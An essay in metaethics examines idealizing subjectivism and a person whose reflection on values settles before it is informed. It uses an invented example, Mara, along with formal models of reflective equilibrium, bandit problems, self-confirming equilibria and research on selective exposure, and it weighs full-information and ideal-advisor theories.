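# Reflection on values that settles before it is informed

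## What it means for reflection on values to settle too early

Idealizing subjectivism is a view in metaethics, which studies what makes claims about value true. It holds that a thing is valuable for a person because they would value it after an idealization procedure, a specified way of improving their knowledge, reasoning or reflection. Some versions require full information, meaning knowledge and a vivid grasp of every fact that could bear on what the person values. Others require a long process of argument, or the removal of attitudes the person would rather not have. A hard case for all of them is a person whose reflection settles too early. This person thinks matters over by a procedure they approve of, reaches beliefs and values that more thinking of the same kind would not change, and is content, but never learns facts that might have changed their mind. An idealizing subjectivist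 has to decide whether what this person then values is what is good for them.

### Why define value by idealized attitudes

The simplest subjectivist theory, which equates what is good for people with what they actually want, fails on ordinary examples. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives two. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail and not benefit her. Another person does not want pineapple because they have never tasted it, even though they would love it and benefit from having it.

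Realists about value, who think that some things are good whatever anyone's attitudes are, can easily explain both examples by saying that people's desires sometimes miss the facts about what is good. Subjectivists cannot give this explanation because, as Sobel puts it, they think that the right sort of desire grounds the truth that something is good for a person, rather than merely tracking a truth that already held. They therefore have to distinguish what people want now from what is good for them without appealing to independent values. They usually do this through idealization, which allows a person to be wrong about their own good because their present attitudes can differ from those they would have after the procedure.

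David Enoch, the critic Sobel is answering, illustrates a problem with this by comparing the procedure to a watch. We know a charged battery improves a watch because there is a correct time that doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would not matter. Similarly, a subjectivist cannot defend one idealization procedure over another by claiming it is more likely to find the right values, because on the subjectivist's account there are no right values until the procedure has run.

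The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, defines the view as follows: something is valuable for its own sake, relative to a person, if and only if, *and because*, that person would have certain evaluative attitudes towards it after an idealization procedure. Evaluative attitudes include desires, judgements, cares and commitments. Without the words "and because", the definition would also fit realists, who can agree that fully informed people value what is good, since goodness is one of the facts such people would know.

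Two of Carlsmith's examples show that idealizing a person's values can involve both correcting factual errors and resolving conflicts between attitudes. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot with no consciousness, and if Alfred knew this he would stop caring about its happiness. Information corrects his error. Harriet feels a sadistic desire for a co-worker to suffer and wishes that she did not feel it. She may have all her facts right, but two of her attitudes conflict, and an idealization that drops the sadistic desire has to favour one over the other. Carlsmith asks why a desire about desires should take priority, since both are only desires. Whatever the answer, a person can thoroughly resolve conflicts like Harriet's without learning any new facts about the world.

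### Carlsmith's case

If there are no independent values to check a procedure against, we need another basis for choosing one. Carlsmith considers three possibilities. The first is to choose a procedure without regard to the person's attitudes, and full information is the strongest candidate of this kind. The second is to use whichever procedure the person actually endorses, and the third is to use the one they would endorse if idealized. The person who settles early is an awkward case for both full information and actual endorsement, for opposite reasons.

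Carlsmith challenges the full-information requirement with the example of a person who has very little interest in the truth. Given a suitable opportunity, this person would reliably and intentionally modify themselves to close off inquiry and hold certain false beliefs permanently. A theorist who insists on full information makes this person's idealized self learn everything before it decides whether to deceive itself, although the actual person would never choose to learn it. Carlsmith questions whether that standard is still the person's own, but calls this doubt fairly minor.

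His objection to actual endorsement is that some people might well endorse procedures that lock in certain values and beliefs very early. They would reach "a stable, permanently ignorant/deceived equilibrium" well before becoming fully informed. The example supports a wider objection. If people's procedural attitudes, their attitudes about how to reflect, decide which procedure counts, then those attitudes become the standard for judging everything else the person values, and are not themselves open to judgement. Yet nearly every idealizing subjectivist also wants the idealized person to know a great deal more than the actual one, which conflicts with deferring to the procedural attitudes of someone who endorses early closure.

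Carlsmith considers it circular to reply that these people would not want such a procedure if they were more idealized, because the reply already assumes a procedure for idealizing them. He does not think self-ratifying procedures, which a person would endorse after going through them, avoid this problem, since brainwashing could leave its victims grateful for it. He does not decide whether early closure is a grim fate or an ideal one, and his own view, that people must ultimately choose for themselves which procedures to trust, does not depend on the answer.

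Carlsmith describes the case in only a few sentences of the essay and offers no evidence that many people are like this. He does not need any, because idealizing subjectivists claim to explain what makes things valuable for anyone at all, and one possible person is enough to raise the question for their view.

The two descriptions differ in a way that matters for blame and for error. The self-modifier wants to be cut off from the truth, while a person who endorses early closure may not, and may even consider the procedure a sensible way to find it.

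Mara is an invented example of this second sort of person. She grew up in a community that has little contact with outsiders, and she is working out whether its life of shared work, worship and obedience to the elders is the best life for her. The community's rule for such questions is to listen to the case for each side until one is well ahead, and then stop listening. Mara endorses the rule. She has watched people make themselves miserable by wavering for years, and when she considered whether to adopt the rule, the case for it was soon well ahead too. Most of what she hears comes from people who stayed. She decides to stay, stops listening, and lives contentedly.

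### When a state is settled

A little notation makes it easier to see what is and is not odd about Mara's position. Let a state *s* consist of a person's beliefs, their values and their rules of reflection. Let a procedure *F* be a function from states to states, so that *F*(*s*) is the state the person is in after one more round of reflection. A state is settled when

*F*(*s*) = *s*.

Another round of reflection then changes nothing, including the rules of reflection, which are part of the state. A state is settled only relative to a procedure, so a different procedure might immediately change the same person's state.

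The equation puts no condition on how much the person knows. If *F* is the procedure of never reconsidering anything, every state is settled, including that of someone who knows almost nothing. If *F* instead has the person take in one new relevant fact each round for as long as any remain, no state is settled until the person has taken in all of them. So to find out whether a settled state is informed, we have to look at the beliefs in it or at how *F* deals with new facts.

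Mara's rule lies between these extremes. Suppose that twenty equally weighted facts bear on her choice, eight favouring staying and twelve favouring leaving, and that "well ahead" means a lead of four. Write (stay, leave) for the numbers she has heard on each side. If the first four facts all favour staying, she stops at (4, 0) with sixteen facts unheard. If the two sides alternate for the first sixteen facts, she reaches (8, 8) and keeps listening, and the last four facts take her to (8, 12), where she decides to leave. Both (4, 0) and (8, 12) satisfy *F*(*s*) = *s*. The same rule and the same facts led to different settled states because the order differed, which philosophers call path dependence. The state (4, 0) is an uninformed settled state, because she reached it before taking in the relevant facts and, under her procedure, she will not hear the rest. The state (8, 12) is an informed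 settled state.

Her decision at (4, 0) could still be right, though. If sixteen of the twenty facts had favoured staying, she could have stopped at the same point, and hearing the rest would have confirmed her choice.

The best-known method of moral philosophy, reflective equilibrium, shares this feature with crude rules like Mara's. Nelson Goodman proposed the method and John Rawls named it. People start from their initial judgements on a subject and look for a few principles that systematize them. Where the principles and judgements conflict, they revise one or the other, and they keep revising until the two fit together. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) reports Richard Brandt's old complaint that this amounts to "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices".

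The same three philosophers had earlier turned the method into a computer model. In it, as Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, explain, an agent has a set of commitments *C* and a theory *T*, and scores each pair by

*Z*(*C*, *T* | *C*₀) = α_A · account(*C*, *T*) + α_S · systematicity(*T*) + α_F · faithfulness(*C* | *C*₀).

Account measures how well the theory's consequences match the commitments. Systematicity is higher for a theory with few principles and many consequences, and faithfulness is higher when the agent keeps more of the initial commitments *C*₀. The three weights α add up to one. In each round, the agent picks the theory that scores best with the current commitments, then the commitments that score best with the new theory. The agent stops when neither choice changes anything. The process always stops because there are finitely many states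 and the score never goes down.

In one run of the procedure, the agent begins with four commitments, two of which contradict each other. It drops the one that is harder to systematize and finds a single principle that implies the other three. It ends up with a consistent set of commitments, made up of that principle and everything that follows from it. But the model draws on a fixed pool of sentences, and none can be added during the process. If the pool lacks a fact that would have greatly changed the outcome, the agent still settles, and its score is no lower.

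The resting point may not have the best possible score even on the model's own measure. Over 500 random sets of initial commitments, Beisbart and colleagues found that 95% of the resting points had the highest possible score, and when they varied the weights instead, 88% did. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, a later and broader comparison of four versions of the model, found no general ranking of the versions and a rather low share of states in which the theory accounts for all the commitments and nothing else. None of this is evidence about how often real people settle in ignorance. The modellers chose the fixed pool as a simplification, and they wanted to show that the method can be made precise. The model does establish that a procedure can remove contradictions, improve a person's views by its own measure at every step, and come to rest, all without any test of whether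 the relevant facts have been included.

Defenders of the method answer by widening it. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* contrasts a narrow equilibrium, between a person's own moral judgements and the principles that systematize them, with a wide one, which also requires the person to consider several rival moral conceptions and the arguments about them. Mara at (4, 0) could be in narrow equilibrium but hardly in wide equilibrium, since she has stopped listening to the rivals. Even so, anyone's equilibrium depends on factual beliefs as well as moral ones. Brun and colleagues summarise an argument by Manuel Cordes that a principle matches a judgement about a case only given beliefs about the facts. His example is the British rule against trying a person twice for the same crime, which lawmakers gave up after DNA testing had changed what people believed about the evidence. Someone who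 had settled on the rule before DNA testing and then stopped following the news could have kept a coherent view.

### Settled, informed, accurate, endorsed

Four properties of a state are easy to confuse. A state is *settled* if another round of the procedure would not change it. It is *informed* if the person has taken in the relevant facts, and *accurate* if the beliefs in it are true. It is *endorsed* if the person approves of it, and of how they got there, by the values and rules they have in that state.

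Mara at (4, 0) is settled and endorses her state. If her elders told her only true things, her beliefs may also be accurate, but she is still not informed. Someone else may know every relevant fact and still waver between medicine and music, because knowing more does not by itself resolve a conflict between things a person wants for their own sake. A man may find the same prejudice in himself after every round of reflection and wish it gone, so his state is settled but he does not endorse it. A consistent person who knows all the relevant facts has no false beliefs about relevant matters, but a person can also have only accurate beliefs and be uninformed, because they have very few beliefs.

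Carlsmith's phrase "ignorant/deceived" also covers several conditions that we should distinguish. In the plain version of the story, Mara is merely ignorant of sixteen facts. Suppose instead that the elders tell her that everyone who leaves falls ill within a year, and she believes them. She now has a false belief that came from someone else. Or suppose that her brother left and writes to her, and she burns his letters unread so that she can go on believing that nobody outside is happy. This is self-deception, in which a person shuts out the evidence against a belief because they want to keep it. Carlsmith's self-modifier is an extreme case.

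The difference between these can matter a lot, because philosophers have required different things of the idealized person. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams required only the absence of false belief, and David Lewis only accurate powers of imagination, while others have required full information. The merely ignorant Mara passes Williams's test, although she is missing sixteen facts. She would probably fail Lewis's, because she has little idea what a life outside would be like, and she plainly fails the test of full information.

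We can ask three questions about Mara. The first is whether she makes a mistake by her own standards when she stops listening. The second is whether she, or anyone else, could tell her state from an informed settled state, since both are stable and she would approve of either once she was in it. The third is whether outsiders who know what she does not may rule out her settled values as a guide to what is good for her.

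On one view, only fully informed values determine what is good for Mara, so her values at (4, 0) do not. On a second view, her settled values do determine it, because she reached them by following her own standards of reflection. Realists think some things are good for her whatever any procedure would lead her to value, and that reflection can at most help her find them. Carlsmith thinks no procedure has authority over her unless she chooses to give it that authority.

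## How reflection can stop before it is informed

Mara settled on staying because she happened to learn four facts in favour of it first. Other people could settle while still uninformed for different reasons. Someone might never have the one experience that would teach them what they are missing. Someone else might make a small set of judgements agree completely and find nothing left to adjust, or might decide to avoid certain facts. None of this requires faulty logic, and several of these reasons can apply to the same person.

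### Stopping rules and the order of evidence

A smaller version of Mara's problem lets us check every possibility. Suppose only five facts bear on her choice, all of equal weight. Two favour staying (S) and three favour leaving (L), so she will leave if she hears all five. She hears one fact at a time and stops as soon as one side leads by a set number of facts. If neither side gets that far ahead, she hears all five and goes with the majority. The table gives her decision for each of the ten possible orders of S and L, with the number of facts she has heard by then in brackets.

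| Order | Lead of one | Lead of two | Lead of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| S S L L L | stay (1) | stay (2) | leave (5) |
| S L S L L | stay (1) | leave (5) | leave (5) |
| S L L S L | stay (1) | leave (5) | leave (5) |
| S L L L S | stay (1) | leave (4) | leave (5) |
| L S S L L | leave (1) | leave (5) | leave (5) |
| L S L S L | leave (1) | leave (5) | leave (5) |
| L S L L S | leave (1) | leave (4) | leave (5) |
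| L L S S L | leave (1) | leave (2) | leave (5) |
| L L S L S | leave (1) | leave (2) | leave (5) |
| L L L S S | leave (1) | leave (2) | leave (3) |

If Mara needs a lead of one fact to settle, she stops at the first fact, and she settles on staying in four of the ten orders. If she needs a lead of two, she settles on staying in one order. If she needs a lead of three, she cannot settle on staying in any order, because only two facts favour it.

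The safer rules take longer. Averaged over the ten orders, Mara hears one fact when she needs a lead of one, 3.6 when she needs two and 4.8 when she needs three, which is close to hearing everything. She also can't pick a safe lead in advance unless she knows roughly how many facts there are on each side, and then she would have little need to listen. In the earlier example, with eight facts for staying and twelve for leaving, even a lead of four fixes her on staying in 4,844 of the 125,970 possible orders, about 4%.

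These fractions are her chances of settling on staying only if every order is equally likely. Since Mara mostly hears from people who stayed, some orders are much more likely than others. If the elders know her rule, they can get her to settle on staying without lying, by telling her all eight facts in favour of staying before anyone else speaks. This works for any required lead up to eight.

The path dependence in this example comes from stopping early, not from how Mara weighs the facts. Five numbers have the same total in any order, so the order would make no difference if she always heard all five facts. But if early facts affected how much weight later ones got, two people could hear all five in different orders and still disagree.

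Someone who stops looking for facts may still take account of those that turn up anyway. In the order S S L L L, with a lead of two, Mara stops searching after the second fact. If she still counted facts that reached her by chance, and a visitor told her the other three, she would change her mind. Her state is settled only if she ignores unsought facts or never encounters them. A person who merely stops searching, and lives among people of every opinion, may not stay settled for long.

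### Choices that produce no new evidence

A person can be open to any evidence and still remain uninformed, because some evidence comes only from trying things. Suppose that Mara's present life is worth 0.5 to her in each period. A life outside would be worth 0.9 with probability 1/4 and 0.3 with probability 3/4, which is 0.45 on average. If she considers only the coming period, she stays, because 0.5 is more than 0.45. She learns nothing about life outside by staying, so she faces the same figures in the next period and stays again. Her probabilities may be reasonable given what she knows, but she never finds out whether life outside would be worth 0.9 or 0.3 to her.

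Looking further ahead changes the calculation. Suppose that one period outside would tell her everything and that she could then come back. The trial costs her 0.05 on average in the first period. With probability 1/4 she discovers the better life and gains 0.4 in every later period, and otherwise she returns to 0.5 and loses nothing more. The expected gain is therefore 0.1 in each later period. Let δ be her discount factor, the value she now gives to one unit of welfare in the next period. Trying is worthwhile when

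−0.05 + 0.1(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) > 0.

The sum in brackets is δ/(1 − δ), so the condition holds when δ is greater than 1/3. It fails only for someone who cares very little about the future, so it may seem that only impatient people can get stuck in this way.

Patience does not always help, however. Economists study such problems as bandit problems, after the slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts, and each pull gives information only about the machine pulled. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied the idea to a shop that does not know how demand depends on price and chooses among a finite set of prices. He showed that even a seller who follows the best possible long-run policy may never learn the truth about demand. Economists later extended this result, usually called incomplete learning, to sellers with a much wider choice of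 actions.

To see why, suppose Mara's trial is less conclusive. If the outside life is the better one, each year there has a 4/5 chance of going well, and if it is the worse one, a 1/5 chance. (The values 0.9 and 0.3 are now averages over many years.) After one bad year, the probability that the outside life is better falls from 1/4 to 1/13. Another year outside would then bring an expected loss of about 0.154. Even if that year showed her for certain which life is better, the expected gain in each later period would be only about 0.031, so the year would be worthwhile only if δ were above 5/6.

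Say that her δ is 0.8. The first year outside is still worth trying, but after a bad first year she should go home and never return. A good year and a bad year cancel out in her estimate, so in general she gives up as soon as the bad years outnumber the good ones. Now suppose that the outside life really is better, and let *q* be the chance that she eventually gives up on it. She does so at once if the first year is bad. If it is good, the bad years have to gain one on the good years twice over. This gives

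*q* = 1/5 + (4/5)*q*²,

and the solution we want is *q* = 1/4. So a quarter of the people in Mara's position would permanently abandon the life that was better for them, although they were patient, reasoned correctly and followed the best policy available. Learning more had a price, and after some bad luck it was no longer worth paying.

Mara has a low estimate of the outside life but no definite false belief about it. Game theorists have described settled states in which people do hold false beliefs. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines an equilibrium in which each player does what is best given their beliefs about how the others play, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in the game. The beliefs can be wrong about situations that never arise. However often the players repeat such an equilibrium, they see nothing that contradicts what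 they believe.

For example, Mara might believe that the elders would shun her if she asked them about life outside, so she doesn't ask. The elders would in fact answer willingly, but they take the members' silence as a sign that nobody wants to know, so they never bring the subject up. Mara and the elders correctly predict each other's day-to-day behavior, and her one false belief is about how they would respond to a question she never asks. This differs from the more familiar Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to what the others would really do. If Mara knew how the elders would respond, she would ask.

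Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999), in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, later refined the concept for players who have information about one another's payoffs. Mara, for example, might know that the elders like to be asked for advice. She could then work out that they would not shun her, without testing it. People can sometimes correct a belief about an untried choice by reasoning from other knowledge, but only if they have that knowledge and think to use it.

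These economic models assume that each outcome has a fixed value to a person, who can recognise that value on experiencing it. Someone reflecting on what to value may not have such a scale. Life outside might change Mara's standards as well as inform her, and she would then have no neutral measure for deciding whether the trial had been worthwhile. A choice can still cut off the evidence that would have led to a different one, as in the economic models.

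### Coherence reached from narrow inputs

The agent in the computer model by Beisbart and colleagues has access to its whole pool of sentences from the start. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023), the philosophers Baumgaertner and Lassiter built a model in which cases arrive one at a time, as thought experiments do in a philosophical debate. They wanted to know whether people who each reach a reflective equilibrium would reach the same one.

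The simulations have ten agents, who do not communicate. A case is a string of yes-or-no answers, such as YYYN, recording which features the case has. If the question is whether Emma knows she has a diamond in her pocket, one feature might be that a thief tried to steal it and failed. An agent's principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, the share of features on which another case may differ from the central one and still fall under the principle. Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them.

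When an agent has no intuition about a case, or its intuition agrees with its principle, it classifies the case as the principle requires. When the intuition and the principle conflict, the agent can change the central case, change the tolerance, drop the intuition or postpone the case. Most agents have a favourite response, which they use at least 90% of the time, and the other agents choose at random. Once an agent has accepted or rejected a case, it never reopens the verdict, and any later change to its principle must be consistent with all its verdicts so far. The agent is in equilibrium when it has classified every case in agreement with its principle. Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the procedure so that every agent reaches equilibrium.

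A conflict can have several equally good solutions. Suppose an agent's central case is YYYN, and it accepts cases that differ from the central case in at most one of four places. It then meets NYYY, which it has an intuition to accept but which differs from YYYN in two places. The agent can resolve the conflict by changing one place in its central case, making it either NYYN or YYYY. Suppose the next case is NNYN and carries no intuition. An agent that moved to NYYN accepts it because it differs in only one place, while an agent that moved to YYYY rejects it because it differs in three. Each verdict is final and limits what that agent can do later.

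When the ten agents began with different principles, they usually ended in nearly ten different equilibria. Starting from the same principle brought them closer together, but they still diverged, and they diverged more when more of the cases carried intuitions, because each conflict gave them another chance to choose differently. Agents who adjusted their tolerance ended up closer together than agents who changed their central case, although some of them became so strict that they accepted no cases at all. The agents reliably ended in few equilibria only when they shared nearly everything: the starting principle, the ways of handling conflicts, the ranking of features, the number of intuitions and the order of the cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are very unlikely ever to have so much in common.

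These results are about people failing to agree. They don't directly show anyone settling too early, because every agent in the simulations considers every case before it stops. In one respect this makes the path dependence more striking than in the five-fact example, where hearing everything removed the effect of order. These agents still disagree after considering all the cases. Part of the reason is that they can't reopen verdicts, a rule Baumgaertner and Lassiter imposed to make sure that each agent would reach an equilibrium. They acknowledge that a procedure for reconsidering old verdicts could be added, but then an agent might never settle.

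The model's definition of coherence is more relevant to early settling. Baumgaertner and Lassiter say that an agent is in a pseudo-reflective equilibrium when its principle agrees with all its verdicts so far but some cases are still unclassified. Every agent starts in this condition because it has no verdicts yet for its principle to conflict with. A person's principles and judgements therefore agree most easily when the person has considered almost nothing. An agent that stopped after three cases could be perfectly coherent, much like Mara at (4, 0).

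Classifying every case does not guarantee that reflection is informed either. If no case carries an intuition, the agent sorts them all by the principle it happened to start with, meets no conflict, and reaches a full equilibrium with that principle unchanged. A later version of the model includes a correct principle for the agents to discover. Seven agents announce their verdicts to their neighbours, who use them mainly to break ties between intuition and principle. When every agent had a correct intuition about each of the 32 cases, the largest group of agreeing agents always found the correct principle. In other runs, the intuitions covered only three cases, just enough to identify the principle, and between one and seven copies of this set were scattered among the agents. Every agent in those runs still reached an equilibrium, but the largest groups that found the correct principle had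 fewer than two members on average. Better-connected agents generally did better, but they could fail even when everyone heard everyone else's verdicts.

Intuitions in these simulations are not facts about the world, and a string of four or five letters is a very crude representation of a way of life. Like the model by Beisbart and colleagues, the simulations therefore can't show how often real reflection ends in ignorance.

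### Deliberate closing of inquiry

When Mara burns her brother's letters unread, she is avoiding evidence deliberately, not running out of time or missing it by accident. Her procedure for reflection now includes a rule against taking in a certain kind of fact, so no letter can unsettle her, whatever it contains. Whether this refusal is irrational and whether people do anything like it are separate questions.

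Psychologists have studied a milder form of this behaviour, which they call selective exposure. In a typical experiment, participants report an opinion or make a decision, such as whether to extend a shop manager's contract. The researcher then offers them a list of articles on the subject, about half of which support their view, and records which ones they choose. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis that statistically pools the results of 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants.

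Hart and colleagues found that people moderately preferred information that supported their view to information that challenged it. The average difference was 0.36 standard deviations (*d* = 0.36, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.39). They convert this to an odds ratio of 1.92, meaning that people were almost twice as likely to choose the supporting information. In a choice between two articles, people would pick the supporting one about 66% of the time. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, told the University of Illinois News Bureau it was good news that people were willing to look at the other side about one time in three.

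The preference varied widely around this average. It was stronger on issues connected with people's lasting values (0.51) than on other issues (0.24), and for subjects such as religion it was 0.48. It was 0.69 among people who scored high on measures of closed-mindedness and 0.11 among those who scored low, though each of these two figures rests on only six groups of participants. These results suggest that a question like Mara's would bring out a fairly strong preference. But people who were confident in their views showed less of it (0.23) than people who were unsure (0.45), perhaps because confident people have less reason to avoid the other side.

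The preference reversed, to −0.39, when the disagreeable information was more useful for the participants' next task, such as a debate. Albarracín gave the example of a buyer who loves a house and still has it inspected. People do look for bad news when they need it, so the preference seen in the laboratory is not a fixed aversion to learning.

These experiments are weak evidence that people close inquiry for good. University students made up 84% of the groups, and most of the studies took place in a laboratory. The participants chose a few articles in one session, and nobody asked them whether they would approve of their choices after thinking about them. People who prefer agreeable articles may also still read plenty of articles they disagree with. If someone picked the agreeable article 66% of the time, and each choice was independent of the last, they would have only about a 1.5% chance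 of picking it ten times in a row. Similarly, readers of online news seek out stories that support their opinions, but they are only slightly less likely to open one that challenges them, and they show no sign of abandoning it once they have started.

Idealized reflection might weaken the preference further, because it removes some of the pressures of ordinary life, including limits on time. In an experiment by Smith, Fabrigar and colleagues, which Hart and colleagues include in their analysis, people preparing to express their opinion showed a preference of 0.99 when they were short of time and 0.26 when they were not. This is only one experiment, though, and more time would not help someone who does not want to know. Carlsmith's self-modifier, for example, would presumably use the extra time to close off inquiry more thoroughly.

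Even a moderate preference can matter a great deal in combination with a stopping rule. Suppose that Mara has an unlimited supply of facts, with two in favour of staying for every three in favour of leaving, and that she stops when one side leads by four. Let *r* be the odds that the next fact she hears favours staying. Her chance of settling on staying is then

*r*⁴/(1 + *r*⁴).

If she takes the facts as they come, *r* is 2/3 and her chance of settling on staying is about 16%. If she already leans towards staying and this multiplies the odds by the 1.92 that Hart and colleagues found, *r* becomes 1.28 and the chance rises to about 73%. The exact percentages mean little, because the calculation applies a laboratory average to a choice about a whole life and assumes that her preference never changes. But in this version Mara will most probably settle on staying even though she burns no letters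 and each fact she hears has a 44% chance of favouring leaving.

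## The view that only fully informed values count

Some philosophers would deny that Mara's reflection has idealized her values at all, regardless of why she stopped listening. On their view, idealizing a person means informing them, and Mara has heard only four of the twenty facts. Her values at (4, 0) may be stable, and she may be happy with them, but they are still the values of someone who knows little about her options.

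Everyday cases make this view attractive. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, imagines wanting to see a man hanged and then learning that he is the defence attorney, not the accused. The desire would vanish, and the change seems obviously for the better. Full-information theories extend this reasoning to every relevant fact, and hold that the desires with authority are the ones a person would have after learning them all.

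### Brandt's test and Railton's advisor

Richard Brandt, who complained that reflective equilibrium reshuffles prejudices, proposed an alternative in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He calls a desire rational if it would survive maximal criticism by facts and logic. This criticism takes place through cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant information to mind at times when it could affect the desire, and nobody praises, scolds or rewards them for the result. Brandt counts only available information, roughly what the science of the person's day accepts and what public evidence supports.

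Mara has so far considered four facts, all of which favour staying. Brandt would have her dwell on the other sixteen as well. If twelve of the twenty favour leaving and she weighs them equally, she would lose her desire to stay. If sixteen favour staying, she would keep it, and Brandt would call it rational even though she never actually hears most of the reasons for it. The test concerns what would happen to the desire if she dwelt on all twenty facts, so her contentment is not evidence of whether the desire is rational.

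In 1986 Peter Railton proposed asking what people would want their actual selves to want, rather than what they would want for themselves, if they were "fully and vividly informed" about themselves and their circumstances and made no errors of reasoning. Philosophers call this informed self an ideal advisor. What the informed self wants for itself is a poor guide to what is good for the actual person. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* gives the example of a person who wants to see a film and may benefit from looking up the starting times. Their informed self already knows the times and has no wish to look them up.

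Mara's advisor knows what every life open to Mara would be like. The advisor may have lost her own taste for communal worship, but that doesn't determine what she wants for Mara, because she has to consider someone in Mara's position, with Mara's skills and attachments. She might want Mara to leave, to stay, or to spend a year away first.

Brandt's and Railton's accounts give different verdicts on the patient Mara, who tried life outside, had one bad year and went home. After that year, the chance that the outside life was better was 1/13. On Brandt's account, her desire to stay at home survives criticism by the available facts, unless other people's experience could improve on that figure. Railton's advisor knows which life was better, and if it was the outside one, she would presumably want Mara to go back outside. Railton's account can therefore criticize where Mara ended up even though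 she made no mistake in her reasoning.

There is a further argument for full information, which concerns stability. The state (4, 0) is settled only under Mara's own rule. A visitor with five true things to say in favour of leaving could overturn it if she would listen. Let *G_f*(*s*) be the state that results when a person in state *s* takes in the true and relevant fact *f*. A fully informed state satisfies

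*G_f*(*s*) = *s* for every such *f*,

whatever the person's rule of reflection, because *f* is already part of *s*. Anyone who disagrees with Mara at (4, 0) can name something she has missed. Nobody can do that to a person who has everything the world can supply. The critic could only claim that this person values the wrong things, and a subjectivist does not believe in wrong values of that kind.

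The argument does not show that full information leads everyone, or even one person, to a single result. If the facts Mara learns early affect how much weight she gives later ones, two fully informed versions of her could reach different results. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require. This person would be fully informed with or without the conversion.

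### Facts for someone who does not want them

This theory seems unfair to Carlsmith's self-modifier, who would never choose to learn the truth. It is unclear why facts he does not want to know should determine what is good for him.

A defender can reply that the view doesn't require the self-modifier to learn the facts. On Railton's account only the advisor needs to know them, and the advisor may even want the actual person to stay ignorant. Suppose the advisor sees that certain false beliefs would give the self-modifier a calm and affectionate life, and that the truth would bring him nothing that either of them cares about. The advisor might well want him to go ahead with the change. On this account, ignorance can be good for a person if their informed advisor would choose it for them.

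That still leaves the question of why the advisor's wishes should matter to him. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises this question by requiring that a person's good connect with what the person cares about. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, illustrates the worry with someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to grasp how this hurts them. If she lacks empathy herself, the advisor's wishes may not move her, much as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to.

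Sarch (2011) examines five arguments Rosati gives for this requirement and concludes that none succeeds. According to Shemmer, Rosati herself also allows that the informed standpoint can have authority if it addresses the concerns that led a person to look for such a standpoint. An informed Mara's judgment would meet this condition. Mara began reflecting, and adopted her rule, to find out whether the community's life was the best one for her, and her informed judgment would answer that question.

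The self-modifier had no such question. A full-information theorist can insist that the self-modifier's good still depends on the verdict of an advisor, even though he would never care about that verdict. This is consistent but hard to reconcile with the idea that his good depends on his own attitudes. Alternatively, the theorist can exempt people who have no interest in truth. But then each person's attitudes decide whether full information applies to them, and the theorist can no longer claim that the theory sets the procedure for everyone.

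### Whether one advisor can know every life

Rosati also objects that the advisor could not exist. Her examples include the choice between a secular and a religious life, which is similar to Mara's. Whichever life we choose, we come to value some of what it contains and become a different person from the one we would have been if we had chosen the other.

Sobel criticized the full-information view in a 1994 paper, though he later defended idealization on the ground that informed desires respond to what an option would really be like. His 1994 argument rests on the claims that a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* sets out this argument and asks whether a scheme for guiding AI by people's idealized wishes has the same problems.

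In the serial version, the advisor could try living the lives one after another and remembering them all. Suppose she spends a lifetime in the city and then a lifetime in the community. She would remember the city during worship, but part of what makes Mara's life what it is for Mara is that she has never known anything else. Reversing the order creates a similar problem, because the advisor would then experience the city as an exile. *Phenomenal Well-Being* (Campbell 2006) gives the example of a set of possible lives that all include 1963. The news of President Kennedy's assassination would have its full effect on the advisor only once, so every later life would feel different to her than it does to the person living it.

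In the amnesia version, the advisor forgets each life before starting the next, then regains all the memories at the end and compares the lives. Sobel objects that remembering a life is not the same as living it, especially after many other lives have transformed her outlook. She may remember Mara's devotion accurately but no longer be able to appreciate it. He adds that the process might drive her mad, and that if we stipulate that she stays sane, she may no longer resemble Mara enough to speak for her. She might also think Mara better off dead because she has known far better lives, just as people sometimes judge life after a disabling accident by comparing it with life before. Her views could also change over time, and we would have no basis for choosing which of her successive opinions to follow.

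Rosati argues that an advisor who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of resolute obtuseness would be too changeable to have a settled character from which to prefer one. Norlin doubts that she has proved a settled character impossible for such an advisor, as opposed to very hard to imagine, but Shemmer thinks the objection succeeds against full-information theories as philosophers usually state them.

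Campbell defends a form of the amnesia version. He compares the advisor to a person who takes each dream for reality while it lasts, then wakes, recalls it vividly and can tell it from waking life. The advisor compares two lives at a time and can revisit any life as often as she likes. A life scores two points when it beats another, one when she can't tell which is better, and none when it loses. If she can't tell whether staying is better than leaving young, or leaving young better than leaving old, but finds staying clearly better than leaving old, then staying scores 3, leaving young 2 and leaving old 1. She gets a ranking even though her near-ties are not transitive.

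Campbell's advisor, however, ranks lives only by how satisfying they feel. Campbell accepts that the advisor might not want the most satisfying life for her actual self, since it could be a serial killer's. The comparison works because he has told her what to look for. Mara values worship and obedience for their own sake, and could reasonably say that ranking lives by felt satisfaction does not answer her question. Campbell also admits that without an independent fact about how satisfying each life is, the problem of conflicting verdicts would return, and that he knows of no adequate solution.

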